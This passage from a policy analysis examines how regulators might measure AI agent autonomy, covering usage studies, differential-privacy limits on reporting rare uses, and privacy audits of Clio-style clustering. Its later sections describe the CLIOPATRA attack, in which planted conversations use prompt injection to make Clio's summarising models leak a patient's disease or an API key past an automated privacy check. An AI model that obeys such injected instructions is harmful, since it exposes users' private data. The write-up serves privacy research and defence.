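New users alone can produce such a fall. Suppose people complete 1,000,000 turns in a week, of which 1,000 last longer than 45 minutes and 2,000 last longer than 30 minutes. The longest 0.1% are the 1,000 turns above 45 minutes, so the 99.9th percentile is 45 minutes. Then new users add another 1,000,000 turns, all shorter than ten minutes. The longest 0.1% now consists of 2,000 turns, and the 99.9th percentile drops to 30 minutes.

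| | Before light users join | After light users join |
|---|---|---|
| Turns in the week | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Turns longer than 45 minutes | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Turns longer than 30 minutes | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 99.9th percentile | 45 minutes | 30 minutes |

A rule that required a review whenever this percentile exceeded 40 minutes would trigger one in the first week but not in the second, even though the same number of agents ran for longer than 45 minutes in both weeks. If a price rise drove casual users away, the percentile would go up and trigger a review even with no additional long runs.

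As with irreversible calls, an absolute count of turns longer than 45 minutes would avoid this but would grow as the product became more popular. Asking for both numbers would show which had changed. The provider could also track a fixed group, such as people who joined in the same month, so that newcomers could not affect the result.

Turn length has other weaknesses as a measure of autonomy. A faster model finishes the same work sooner, and Anthropic had recently released a mode that generates output 2.5 times as fast. An agent that splits its work among several helpers also finishes sooner, even if it does more in total. Results vary with the population and the unit measured. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* used a separate set of Claude Code data and measured whole sessions rather than turns. It found that the top 0.1% of sessions ran for more than an hour.

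Early users accounted for a disproportionate share of agent activity in figures published by Perplexity, an AI search company. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) covers Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in agent, from its launch on 9 July to 22 October 2025. People who got access at launch made up 4.3% of users but made 18.9% of the queries that used the agent. Those who got access when Comet opened to everyone on 2 October made up 67.4% of users but made 32.7% of these queries. The launch group made nine times as many of these queries per person as the October group.

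Much of that gap may be because the launch group had access for about 15 weeks of the study and the October group for three. Dividing by days of access reduces the ninefold difference to slightly less than twofold. Early users still appear more active, but a regulator who used the ninefold figure without this adjustment would greatly overestimate how much newcomers lower an average.

### What later studies add

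Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but 20% of those about how to do it.

Each prompt led to about ten actions on average, but in about 2% of sessions the average was above 100 actions per prompt, and in about one in 2,300 it was above 500. A human was involved in these sessions, but there is little room to approve each step when one prompt leads to 500 actions.

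Long chains of actions can reflect expertise rather than carelessness. A prompt from someone Claude rated as an expert in the task led to about 12 actions, compared with about five for a novice. Experts' sessions were also more likely to succeed. About 15% of novice sessions had success confirmed by hard evidence, such as a passed test, compared with 28–33% of sessions at intermediate level or above. A trigger based on actions per prompt would therefore tend to flag skilled users first.

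The study also shows that use of a single product can change substantially in seven months. The share of sessions devoted to fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. Operating software, including deployment and configuration, rose from 14% to 21%, while writing and data analysis roughly doubled to about 20%. A deployment mistake can immediately affect a service that people are using, whereas draft code can be reviewed first, so the risk per session could rise even if the number of sessions stayed the same. Anthropic's *How people are using Claude Cowork* (2026) suggests similar variety in the use of its agent for office work, where about half of use was for tasks that are rarely the core of anyone's job.

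Anthropic checked some of these classifications against independent data. Claude Code automatically records whether a session added or deleted lines of code, and more than 90% of the sessions the classifier labelled as creating or modifying code had such changes. Irreversibility is harder to check this way, because a record of a deletion does not show whether there was a backup.

Using OpenAI's data, Johnston and colleagues found that the number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold between January and June 2026. They also had a model estimate how long each request would take an experienced person. The share of individual users who sent at least one request estimated at eight hours or more in a month rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. These shares come from a 0.1% sample of individual accounts that allowed OpenAI to train on their data, so they may not hold for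 businesses.

The share of users who send at least one request above eight hours also depends on how many requests people send. If one request in 100 is that large, someone who sends ten a month has about a 10% chance of sending at least one, and someone who sends 30 has about a 26% chance. The share of users can therefore rise without any change in the typical request. The share of requests above eight hours would be a better basis for a trigger on task size than the share of users.

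A small share of users accounts for much of this activity. Fewer than 1% of active individual users of ChatGPT or Codex used Codex in the 28 days before the study's cut-off, yet Codex generated 16.5% of the two products' output for individual users, measured in tokens. Among OpenAI staff, the median user's agents ran for 2.5 hours on 11 June, while the agents of a user at the 99th percentile ran for about 71 hours a day because many worked in parallel. A count of users would give these heavy users little weight, and a measure of single turns would miss their parallel work.

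Providers also differ in what they count as agent use. Johnston and colleagues report that 60.3% of Codex turns and 21.9% of ChatGPT turns used at least one tool. Yang and colleagues use a stricter definition for Comet, under which the agent must control the browser or act in another application, such as email. They exclude web searches because these retrieve information without changing anything. Counting web searches as tool calls would lower the irreversible share in the example trigger, because it would add harmless calls to the total.

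Under the stricter definition, programming appears to be a smaller part of agent use. Productivity tasks made up 36% of Comet's agent queries, learning and research 21%, media 16% and shopping 10%, and 55% of all agent queries were for personal purposes. The ten most common tasks, which included help with exercises and product searches, also made up 55% of queries, and none of the ten was sending a message or buying something. Those actions are among the study's 90 task types, so a provider with a similar list could report how often users request them. However, these would be counts of requests, and an agent may fail to complete a purchase or stop to ask first.

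Even within one company, how long an AI works by itself can depend heavily on the product. Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, compared sessions that began with nearly identical queries in Perplexity's search product and in Computer, its more autonomous agent. Computer worked by itself for 26 minutes per session and Search for 33 seconds. Matching the queries largely rules out bigger tasks as the explanation, which most comparisons over time don't do. If a provider moved its customers from a product like Search to one like Computer, a trigger based on running time could fire within days, even though the customers were asking for the same things.

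| Study | Unit | Period | Use left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, API | Single tool calls | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Agents built on other companies' models |
| Anthropic, Claude Code | Interactive sessions | October 2025 to April 2026 | Automated runs and use through other companies' coding software |
| Johnston and colleagues, running time | Hours of agent work per user per day | April to June 2026 | Non-interactive runs, such as batch scripts |
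| Yang and colleagues | Queries that activate the agent | July to October 2025 | Business and government accounts, private browsing and users who opted out of model training |

Leaving out automated runs is a particular problem for a trigger, because human supervision is likely to be weakest there. In these runs a program starts the agent, often with nobody watching. Anthropic acknowledges that the non-interactive use it excluded from the Claude Code study is a substantial share of activity, and calls measuring it a priority for future work. Its API sample probably includes many automated agents, but only as separate tool calls, which can't show how long an agent ran before a person looked at its work.

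## What formal privacy guarantees cost in the ability to see rare uses

Even a provider that recorded every automated run would have to decide which figures to release. Under privacy rules, providers usually withhold figures about small groups, because a description of what four customers did can identify one of them. But dangerous uses of agents may also be rare, or confined to a few accounts. If one criminal group uses agents to move stolen money, a provider's published statistics will probably omit it for the same reason that they omit harmless uses by a few customers.

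### What a minimum group size hides

Suppose a provider withholds any cluster with fewer than 50 tool calls or fewer than 50 accounts. In a random sample of 1,000,000 calls, a use that makes up less than 0.005% of all calls (one in 20,000) will appear fewer than 50 times on average, so the provider can expect to withhold it. In a sample of 250,000, the same is true of any use below 0.02% (one in 5,000).

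These limits are approximate because sampling is random. In the larger sample, a use with a share of exactly 0.005% would reach 50 calls about half the time, and one with a share of 0.004% would do so about 7% of the time. A share of 0.004% can still be a lot of activity, amounting to 40,000 calls if the provider handles a billion in the period.

A larger sample lowers the limit. A provider would have to analyse 50 million conversations to expect 50 examples of a use that occurs once in a million. At the price Tamkin and colleagues estimated in 2024, this would cost about $24,000 for short chats, which large companies could afford.

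A larger sample cannot reveal a use that comes from fewer than the minimum number of accounts. If one customer's agents made 3,000,000 risky calls out of a provider's 300,000,000, a sample of 1,000,000 would contain about 10,000 of them. That is far more than 50, but the provider would never show the cluster because it comes from a single account. If the calls were irreversible, they would still count towards the total in the example trigger, since many other customers also make irreversible calls. The regulator would see the share rise by up to a percentage point without any description of the cause.

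Withholding a small number doesn't always hide it. Anthropic gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations in which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium, so the one remaining conversation must be in the withheld "high" category. Anthropic treats this as a privacy harm only if it helps someone learn about an identifiable person, small group or organisation. A stricter provider could also withhold the "medium" figure, but would then lose a result about 29 conversations to protect one.

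### What differential privacy guarantees

Comparing two reports can reveal what one person did, even if each report meets a minimum group size. If one report counts 60 accounts that used an agent for debt advice, and a second counts 59 after one customer has left, anyone who knows who left can infer that the customer used the agent for debt advice. Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to the results.

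The formal definition compares two datasets, *x* and *x*′, that are identical except that one contains an extra record. A method *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results *E*,

Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *E*] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × Pr[*M*(*x*′) ∈ *E*] + δ.

Epsilon (ε), also called the privacy budget, limits how much one record can change the probability of any result. At ε = 1, a result can be at most 2.72 times as likely with the record as without it; at ε = 0.1, at most 1.11 times. Delta (δ) is a tiny allowance for exceptions, and the simplest methods set it to zero. A "record" can be one conversation or everything from one account. Using the whole account protects people much better because many have hundreds of conversations.

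The standard way to publish a count under this guarantee is the Laplace mechanism. The provider works out Δ, the most that one account could change the count, and adds random noise from a distribution with a sharp peak at zero. The density of the noise at *z* is 1/(2*b*) × e<sup>−|*z*|/*b*</sup>, where the scale *b* equals Δ/ε. Adding or removing one account shifts the true count by at most Δ, which changes the probability of any published number by a factor of at most e<sup>Δ/*b*</sup> = e<sup>ε</sup>.

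For the example trigger, suppose the provider counts 1,000,000 tool calls, which puts the threshold at 10,000 irreversible calls. If it counts at most 100 calls from each account and sets ε at 1, the noise scale is 100. A count of 9,500 irreversible calls is 500 below the threshold, and the probability that noise would push the count over is ½ × e<sup>−500/100</sup>, or about 0.34%.

The total number of calls also depends on who is in the data, so it needs protection too. The provider can protect both counts by subtracting 1% of all calls from the number of irreversible calls, adding noise to the difference, and publishing the result. The trigger fires if the result is above zero. One account can change the difference by at most 99, so a noise scale of 100 is enough.

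### Why frequent reports need more noise

Agent use can change within weeks, so a regulator might prefer weekly reports to annual ones. But each report reveals a little more about the same accounts. Under a rule called basic composition, the epsilons of separate reports add up. Splitting a yearly total of 1 evenly across 52 weekly reports gives each an epsilon of 1/52 and a noise scale of 5,200.

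| Reports per year | Epsilon for each report | Noise scale | Chance that a count 500 below the line fires the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 0.34% |
| 4 | 1/4 | 400 | 14% |
| 12 | 1/12 | 1,200 | 33% |
| 52 | 1/52 | 5,200 | 45% |

These figures assume that each report covers 1,000,000 calls. With weekly reports, even a provider with no irreversible calls would appear to have more than 10,000 in about 7% of weeks, which would trigger roughly four unnecessary reviews a year.

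The noise does not grow with traffic, however. If each weekly report covered a billion calls, the line would be at 10,000,000 and a noise scale of 5,200 would amount to about 0.0005 percentage points. A large provider that counts all its calls could therefore publish the overall irreversible share every week with almost no loss of accuracy. Small providers and rare categories would lose much more accuracy.

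More refined composition rules, which allow a small δ, can also reduce the noise, making it grow roughly with the square root of the number of reports. A regulator that needs only a yes or no could use the sparse vector technique, which compares a noisy count with a noisy threshold each week and announces only the first crossing. The standard form would here use noise scales of 400 for each count and 200 for the threshold, regardless of the number of weeks. The regulator could then reliably distinguish 5,000 irreversible calls from 10,000, but not 9,500 from 10,000, and the public would get no weekly figures.

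None of these methods can reliably detect a lone account. If a trigger has a 0.34% chance of firing without a certain customer, then at ε = 1 it has at most a 0.92% chance of firing with that customer, whatever the customer did. This limit follows from the definition, so a better algorithm cannot avoid it. Any published result that reliably changed because of one customer would reveal something about that customer. Five accounts acting together could raise the chance to at most 50%.

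### Why a cap undercounts heavy users

The noise scale of 100 depends on counting only 100 calls per account, either the first 100 or a random 100, and ignoring the rest. This might lose little for ordinary chat, but a small share of users accounts for much of agent activity, as in OpenAI's Codex data.

A provider might have 9,000 light accounts that make 50 calls each, of which 0.5% are irreversible, and ten heavy accounts that make 55,000 calls each, of which 2% are irreversible. The true share of irreversible calls would be about 1.3%, so the example trigger should fire.

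| Most calls counted per account | Calls counted | Irreversible calls counted | Share before noise | Noise scale at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 451,000 | 2,270 | 0.50% | 100 |
| 5,000 | 500,000 | 3,250 | 0.65% | 5,000 |
| 55,000 | 1,000,000 | 13,250 | 1.3% | 55,000 |

With a cap of 100, the published share is precise but wrong, because it reflects almost only the light accounts. Raising the cap to 55,000 removes this bias but adds noise with a scale about four times the count. A cap of 5,000 does poorly on both bias and noise. Counting more customers would reduce the noise relative to the count, but a low cap would still bias the result.

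On an API, one account may belong to a company with thousands of employees. Anthropic regards exposing an organisation's plans as a breach of commercial confidentiality rather than personal privacy, though it tries to prevent both. A reporting rule could use that distinction by adding noise to public statistics and requiring providers to tell the regulator, in confidence, about business accounts that make very many irreversible calls. Those accounts would lose the formal guarantee, but the noisy statistics could never reveal them anyway.

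### Private summaries written from keywords

Counting is the easy case for differential privacy. Written descriptions of clusters are harder, because a language model that has read a conversation might repeat any part of it. *Urania*, from Google Research, solves this by never showing the conversations to the model that writes the final descriptions. It works in four steps:

1. A language model summarises each conversation and a second model turns the summary into an embedding, much as in Clio.
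2. A differentially private version of k-means finds the cluster centres, and the system assigns each conversation to the nearest one. It adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips those that appear too small.
3. For a sample of conversations in each remaining cluster, a model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. The system counts the keywords, adds noise and keeps the most frequent.
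4. A model writes a description of the cluster from those keywords alone.

The last step uses no privacy budget, because nothing computed only from private results can weaken their guarantee. Unlike Clio's, this protection doesn't depend on a model following an instruction to leave out names.

The keyword list could leak information, since an unusual word might come from one person's conversation. In one of their methods for building the list, the Google researchers have a model suggest three to five keywords per conversation and keep only those that are common enough after adding noise. With ε = 1, δ at one in a million and up to five keywords per conversation, their formula requires a noisy count above 66 conversations. Keywords for rare uses therefore tend to be dropped before the system describes any clusters. A list drawn from public data avoids this loss, so a provider could add terms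 for known dangers in advance.

The noise can also produce false clusters. If it pushes an empty cluster over the size threshold, the system gives it random keywords and describes it anyway, because omitting it would reveal that it was empty.

To measure the loss of quality, the researchers built a simplified copy of Clio, whose code is not public, and ran the copy and the private system on a public collection of chats. They then checked how many of the topics in the copy's summaries also appeared in the private system's summaries. The table gives the sum of the epsilons for the clustering, the cluster sizes, the keyword counts and the keyword list.

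| Setting, as the researchers label it | Total epsilon | Topics preserved |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy | No limit | 91% |
| Very low privacy | 17 | 72% |
| Low privacy | 14 | 46% |
| Medium privacy | 8 | 27% |
| High privacy | 5 | 8% |

Working from keywords alone loses about a tenth of the topics, and the noise causes the rest of the loss. Even the "high privacy" setting is weak by the formal measure, since ε = 5 allows a result to be up to 148 times as likely with a given conversation as without it. The real leakage may be far smaller, because epsilon describes the worst case. Still, a provider that wanted to use this method with ε = 1, as in the earlier examples, would presumably preserve even fewer topics.

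The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the weakest private setting to 300 at the strongest. Between the two weakest settings, the number of clusters fell by only 11%, while the share of topics preserved fell by 36%. The researchers suspect that private clustering systematically leaves out certain types of conversation, but they could not determine which. For a regulator, this is worse than losing detail uniformly, because the missing types might include the dangerous ones.

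Other measures of quality barely changed. When a language model compared the two systems' summaries of the same conversations, it chose the private ones 62–70% of the time. But the published examples suggest that it favored broader summaries. When one user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the Clio copy put the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication", and the private system put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". When the model scored each summary separately on a scale of 1 to 5, both systems averaged below 1.4, so the Clio copy was not very good either.

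*Urania* also protects each conversation rather than each person, and it leaves protection for whole users as an open problem. Because each conversation takes place in only one week, every weekly report could use the full epsilon without weakening the guarantee for any single conversation. But someone who talks to an agent every day would have much less protection than the stated epsilon suggests.

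### Open-ended discovery and fixed counters

Clustering can reveal uses that nobody thought to count, but it needs many similar cases of each use to fall into one cluster, meet the minimums and share a description.

A category fixed in advance can be measured by its total, even if each kind of action in it is too rare to report separately. For example, a sample of 1,000,000 tool calls might contain 300 kinds of irreversible action, such as cancelling a booking or wiping a disk, with 40 calls of each kind. If the minimum cluster size were 50 calls, a clustering system that separated the kinds perfectly would withhold all 300 clusters. A counter for irreversible calls would show 12,000, or 1.2% of the sample, and the example trigger would fire.

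A provider can combine the two methods by searching internally for new uses and then adding a counter for each one that matters. Anthropic's internal safety runs already drop the minimum group sizes. The regulator would have to rely on the provider to report its findings, including any that could lead to stricter oversight.

### What a share of 0.002% means

Before the US midterm elections, Anthropic published some very small shares of conversations. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes using Anthropic Insights to analyze 250,000 conversations. According to EconoTimes' *Claude Will Add State-Based Voting Answers and Official Results* (2026), these were a random sample of US consumer conversations on Claude.ai from 21 to 27 September. Multiplying each share by 250,000 gives the approximate number of conversations it represents.

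| Category | Reported share | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Politics, public policy or social issues | 5.75% | 14,375 |
| Elections or voting | 0.51% | 1,275 |
| Asking whom or what to vote for | 0.01% | 25 |
| Requests that broke Anthropic's election rules | 0.002% | 5 |

The two smallest categories would fall below the illustrative minimum of 50. Anthropic's actual minimum may be lower, or it may not apply to totals like these, which don't describe what anyone wrote.

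The shares may not come directly from counts, though. EconoTimes reports that 0.01% was the upper end of a 95% confidence interval, so Anthropic probably found fewer than 25 requests for voting advice. If the 0.002% is also an upper end, the sample may have contained only one rule-breaking request, or none. If the 0.002% represents five conversations, random sampling alone leaves a range of about 2 to 12 around that count. A regulator would need the raw counts and the intervals to tell these cases apart.

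Classifier errors matter even more at this scale. A classifier that wrongly flagged one ordinary conversation in 50,000 would produce five false alarms in this sample, enough to account for the entire reported share. Staff could check whether the flags were correct by reading five conversations, but they would have to give up the rule that nobody reads them.

Differential privacy would add little noise to a single published count. If Anthropic counted at most one conversation per account and published only the number of violations with ε = 1, the noise would change that number by no more than three about 95% of the time. Publishing all four counts under the same epsilon would increase the noise scale from 1 to 4, because one conversation can belong to every category. The 95% range would then be 12 either way, which would hardly affect a count of 1,275 but would make a count of five meaningless.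 Counting all conversations instead of a sample would reduce the sampling uncertainty and the relative size of the noise.

Fixed categories also make it possible to track changes over time. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that more than 5% of US conversations on Claude.ai on Election Day were about elections or voting, about ten times the September share. In a sample of 250,000, that would be more than 12,500 conversations, compared with 1,275 in September. An annual average would have largely hidden the surge. Weekly reports that counted one conversation per account and split a yearly epsilon of 1 would have had a noise scale of 52, too small to hide the increase.

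## Experiments and audits that test the privacy claims

When Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio's privacy in 2024, their automated grader found nothing private in the cluster descriptions, but nobody was trying to make the system leak private information. In 2026, researchers attacked a copy of Clio, and Anthropic gave outside auditors a set of real results to attack.

### How planted conversations can expose a real one

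*CLIOPATRA*, by researchers at University College London, the University of California, Riverside, and Google, describes an attack on a local copy of Clio. The researchers invented 100 patients and had Claude write a realistic message to an AI assistant about each one, giving the patient's age, sex, symptoms and disease. They added one message at a time to 1,000 real chats from WildChat and ran Clio on the mixture. The attacker knew the patient's age, sex and one symptom, and tried to identify the patient's disease from a list of possible ones.

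The attack exploits the minimum group size. If Clio withholds clusters of fewer than 50 conversations, the attacker plants 49 that resemble what the patient probably wrote. If Clio groups the patient's message with them, the cluster reaches 50 and Clio publishes a description of it. The planted conversations mention no disease, so any disease in the description must be the patient's. Because Clio also requires a minimum number of accounts, the attacker would have to spread the planted conversations over many accounts.

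The planted conversations also contain instructions for the language models inside Clio. A model summarising a conversation may follow instructions in the text as if they came from its operator, a weakness known as prompt injection. These instructions make the first model pass them on intact and the second model put medical details in the cluster description.

The attack works only if Clio's first summary mentions the patient's disease. Claude's summaries named the disease for 49% of the patients and the age for 22%, despite an instruction to leave out identifying details. It is debatable whether this breaks Clio's rules, because the instruction lists names and addresses but not illnesses. The researchers reply that Anthropic's broader privacy claims do cover age, sex and disease.

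Another test of the attack used a less debatable secret. In 100 invented requests to build an app, the user gave a company name and an API key, a password that lets software use a service. An attacker who knew the company and the type of app recovered the key in 56 cases. This test is closer to how people use agents, since coding agents often need such keys. But each request also asked the assistant to reproduce the key exactly, which may have made the key more likely to appear in the first summary.

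Clio's final automated check caught none of the 163 medical leaks that researchers gave it. Each was a cluster description that had revealed a patient's disease, and they came from copies of Clio built on four families of models. Clio removes descriptions rated 2 or below, but the check rated all of these higher and gave more than half the top score of 5. The checking model's stated reasoning was that an age, a sex and a common illness do not identify anyone. This holds for most readers but not for the attacker, who already knows whose details they are.

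### Why the reported success rates differ

The first version of the paper reported a success rate of 39%. The revised version reports up to 65%, and in one setting the rate is above 90%. These figures come from different models, amounts of prior knowledge and ways of counting success.

The 65% comes from a copy of Clio built on Qwen, a family of models from Alibaba. In that version of the attack, the attacker names a disease only if a published description reveals it, and is right nearly every time. On a copy built on Claude, the attacker named a disease for only 17% of patients using the same method.

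The 39% is for Claude, but it includes guesses. When no description revealed a disease, the attacker guessed from the age, sex and symptom. Guessing alone was right 22% of the time. If *c* is the share of patients whose disease the system reveals and *b* is the success rate of guessing, the total success rate should be roughly

*c* + (1 − *c*) × *b*.

With *c* at 17% and *b* at 22%, this gives 35%, close to the 34% that the researchers measured when the attacker searched the descriptions for matching words. Having a language model look for subtler clues raised the rate to 39%. Better guessing also raises the total without any further leak. When the researchers used worked examples to improve the guesses, the success rate rose to 36% for guessing alone and 44% for the word-search attack.

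| Models in the copy of Clio | Chats analysed | Symptoms known | Disease revealed by Clio | Success including guesses | Guessing alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 1,000 | 1 | 65% | 71% | 22% |
| Qwen | 1,000 | 5 | 77% | 93% | 50% |
| Claude | 1,000 | 1 | 17% | 34% | 22% |
| Claude | 1,000 | 5 | 26% | 63% | 50% |
| Claude | 100,000 | 5 | 2% | 52% | 50% |

The last row is the most relevant to a large provider. The researchers kept the average cluster at 50 chats, so Clio made about 20 clusters from 1,000 chats and about 2,000 from 100,000. With so many similar clusters, Clio seldom grouped the patient's message with the planted ones. The attack still exposed two of the 100 patients, and with so few cases, the true rate could be from about 0.2% to 7%. The researchers argue that privacy should be judged by the worst case, and for those two patients the protection failed completely. They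 consider runs on 1,000 or 10,000 chats inherently unsafe, which matters for a provider that wants to study a small group of customers.

Differential privacy, the remedy the researchers favour, reduced the attacker's accuracy on Claude from 100% to 48% even at a very weak setting (ε = 25). One of the researchers, Peter Kairouz of Google, also worked on *Urania*, the private system they used for this comparison.

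### Descriptions that quote users

Some systems leak private data even when nobody attacks them. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) tested what happens when cluster descriptions quote the conversations they summarise. The test used 3,000 short generated conversations, each with a 60% chance of containing a planted string, such as an invented email address or phone number. Of the 52 clusters that contained planted strings, 50 had descriptions that leaked at least one. The risk to any one user was much lower, because each description quoted only a few conversations, and only 51 of the 1,835 planted strings (2.8%) leaked.

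Mehta then withheld clusters of fewer than 25 conversations and automatically deleted text that looked like an identifier. Together, these measures stopped all the measured leaks but reduced the number of published clusters from 54 to 32. He did not test them separately, but deletion probably prevented most of the leaks. All 32 remaining clusters contained planted strings, and in the earlier run only two clusters with planted strings had not leaked. If the clusters were the same in both runs, at least 30 of the 32 would have leaked without deletion.

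The deletion rules included patterns that matched the planted strings, so they would probably do worse on real secrets. The test also counted only exact copies, so it would miss a description such as "a ten-person bakery behind on its rent because of a hospital stay", even though neighbours might recognise the owner from it.

Clio is supposed to paraphrase, so Mehta's leak rate doesn't apply to it. But his result suggests that illustrating agent statistics with real tool calls could expose private data, because a call that sends an email has to contain the recipient's address, and other calls contain file names or account numbers.

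### What the Imperial College auditors tried

Removing names may not protect people if an attacker can search the web. Anthropic published partly redacted interviews with professionals about their use of AI. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) reports using language models with web search to match scientists' accounts of their projects in these interviews to published papers, which identified some of the scientists. A cluster description gives such an attacker less information about any one person, because it normally covers dozens of people.

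*Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a privacy audit that Anthropic arranged before releasing the clusters from a pilot with outside researchers. Anthropic gave the clusters to the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London, which looks for weaknesses from an attacker's perspective. The auditors had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits, with an offer of more. According to Anthropic, they did not re-identify anyone or find any other breach of its privacy standard.

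The auditors did link one cluster to a popular open-source project. When many people use the same software tool, distinctive phrases from it can end up in the cluster description. Anthropic does not count this as a breach because the link identifies a tool, not its users. Besides raising its minimum group sizes, the company plans to make descriptions less likely to repeat distinctive phrases and to try the auditors' method on future releases.

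The same pattern could be more serious for business agents. If thousands of a bank's employees use an internal tool, each through their own account, a cluster could meet any reasonable minimum size and still identify the bank. The audit could not measure this risk, because the pilot used only consumer conversations and left out API, Team and Enterprise customers.

The auditors worked from Anthropic's threat model, which defines the attackers and harms the system must guard against. It covers four kinds of harm: linking a person to their use of Claude, learning a sensitive fact about a person, learning such a fact about a small group, and exposing an organisation's private plans. The attacker is a "motivated intruder", the UK data protection regulator's term for a competent person who will use any public resource. Anthropic assumes this person also has the most capable AI models and knows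 how Clio works.

An attack can succeed without singling anyone out. Anthropic gives the example of an attacker narrowing a cluster to 20 real people. This is a minor concern for a cluster about enjoying swimming, but a much greater one for a cluster about ending a relationship.

### The dispute over planted conversations

Anthropic's intruder works only from published results. The company also considered an attacker who plants conversations, and judged this possible but requiring effort "far out of proportion to the reward". The attacker would not know what the researchers were studying, or when to act, because Anthropic announces the sampling dates only after a study. The planted conversations would also have to be picked in a random sample from a very large volume of traffic, form a large enough cluster, and pass automated and human review.

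*CLIOPATRA* responds that an audit should assume a stronger adversary. The Imperial team received results from past conversations, so it could not have planted any. Its failure to identify anyone is good evidence about people who only read the published clusters, but little evidence about those who try to influence them. Anthropic's position is also somewhat inconsistent. It treats no part of its method as secret, yet its defence against planted conversations relies partly on keeping a study's dates and questions secret until the study is over.

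Random sampling protects the target well but is a weak defence against planting. If a provider analyses one conversation in 100, a given conversation of the target's has a 1% chance of being included, while an attacker who plants 4,900 conversations can expect 49 of them in the sample. Anthropic has reported far larger operations. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), it accused three Chinese AI companies of generating over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models on Claude's answers. It later attributed more than 151 million exchanges to operators linked to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day, according to the radio station WDEZ. *CLIOPATRA* cites Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), as evidence that large-scale planting is realistic.

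But the target's own conversation still has only a 1% chance of being in the sample, however many others the attacker plants. An attacker targeting 1,000 people this way would need to plant 4.9 million conversations, and only about ten of the targets would be in the sample. At the 2% success rate for large samples, the attacker would have less than a one-in-five chance of exposing anyone. The sample would also contain about 49,000 planted conversations, or a fifth of the total if it were the size of those in Anthropic's pilot. On these figures, Anthropic is right that the attack is not worth the effort.

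It is harder to tell how much human review adds. Anthropic's staff read every cluster description before sharing it with the pilot's researchers. *CLIOPATRA* includes a stealthier attack that replaces the patient's age and sex with a number only the attacker would recognise. On Claude, this reduced the share of descriptions that mentioned age or sex from 100% to 18%, and the attack still worked about as often. *CLIOPATRA* did not test whether people would notice these descriptions, and an unexplained number might make a careful reviewer suspicious.

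In March, the privacy specialist Damien Desfontaines commented on the attack in *Research highlight*. He argued that companies should state exactly which attackers a "privacy-preserving" system can withstand, as designers of encryption have to. He added that Clio might be safe enough in practice, since Anthropic sampled conversations and was not sharing the data publicly. Anthropic has since published a threat model, which partly meets his demand. But it has also released the pilot's clusters publicly, so outsiders can now read them without an employee's help.

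### What a fixed reporting schedule would change

A deployment-based trigger would remove some of the obstacles to attackers that Anthropic relies on. Providers need to know in advance what they must report and when, and if those rules are public, attackers will know too. The sampling dates are already less secret in Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude for work. The March report (Anthropic, 2026) used a sample from 5 to 12 February. By the time of the *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), the company was sampling some conversations every day, so an attacker would no longer need to guess the week.

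Regular reports would also give an attacker more chances. If someone discusses an illness with Claude once a week and the provider samples 1% of conversations, there is about a 41% chance that at least one of those conversations will be sampled within a year. Anthropic assumes in its threat model that combining studies won't help an attacker, because each study has its own sample and dates. The company would revisit that assumption if it supported research that tracks use over time, and a trigger requires that kind of tracking. A provider that analysed every conversation to find rare uses would lose the protection of sampling.

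These risks come mainly from written descriptions. The example trigger needs only the number of irreversible calls and the total number of calls, neither of which can reveal a patient's disease. *CLIOPATRA* warns that fixed categories can also reveal information if there are many of them. An attacker could use fake accounts to push a rare category over the minimum, then subtract those accounts from the published count to see whether anyone else was in it. This attack would reveal little if the category were as broad as "irreversible". A regulator could therefore require the totals on fixed dates and sample written descriptions during random, unannounced periods.

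Planted activity could still distort the totals. Anthropic treats this as a threat to the quality of research, not to privacy, and considers it impractical for the same reasons. But a trigger would give people a motive to plant activity, since a company might want to force a review on a rival. If the rival handled a billion tool calls, of which 0.8% were irreversible, about 2 million extra irreversible calls would push its share over the 1% threshold. The attacker's agents could make these calls by sending emails to addresses the attacker controls. Random sampling would not help, because a fair sample contains planted calls in the same proportion as the full traffic.

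Keeping a provider below the threshold would take far more effort. If 1.2% of its billion calls were irreversible, someone would have to add 200 million harmless calls to bring the share down to 1%. The provider has the strongest motive to do this and could generate the calls with its own agents.

If the provider counted at most 100 calls per account, the rival's attacker would need more than 20,000 accounts, though the three Chinese companies allegedly had more than that. The provider could instead exclude accounts it identifies as fraudulent, but it would then be deciding which irreversible calls to leave out of its own total. An outside reviewer would need to see the excluded accounts to check that the provider had not removed real customers to stay below the threshold.

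## How long usage records are kept, and who can demand them

A reviewer can examine excluded accounts only if someone has kept their records, but zero data retention contracts require the provider to discard prompts and responses after processing them. Providers could offer these contracts because their safety systems checked each request as it arrived. Agents made that arrangement less effective, and OpenAI and Anthropic each proposed a replacement in 2026.

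### Why one request is not enough

Someone can also spread misuse over separate conversations, in steps that each look harmless. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* gives an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, then asks in a later conversation about remote access or what security tools can detect. Either question could come from a security researcher, but together they may point to a planned attack.

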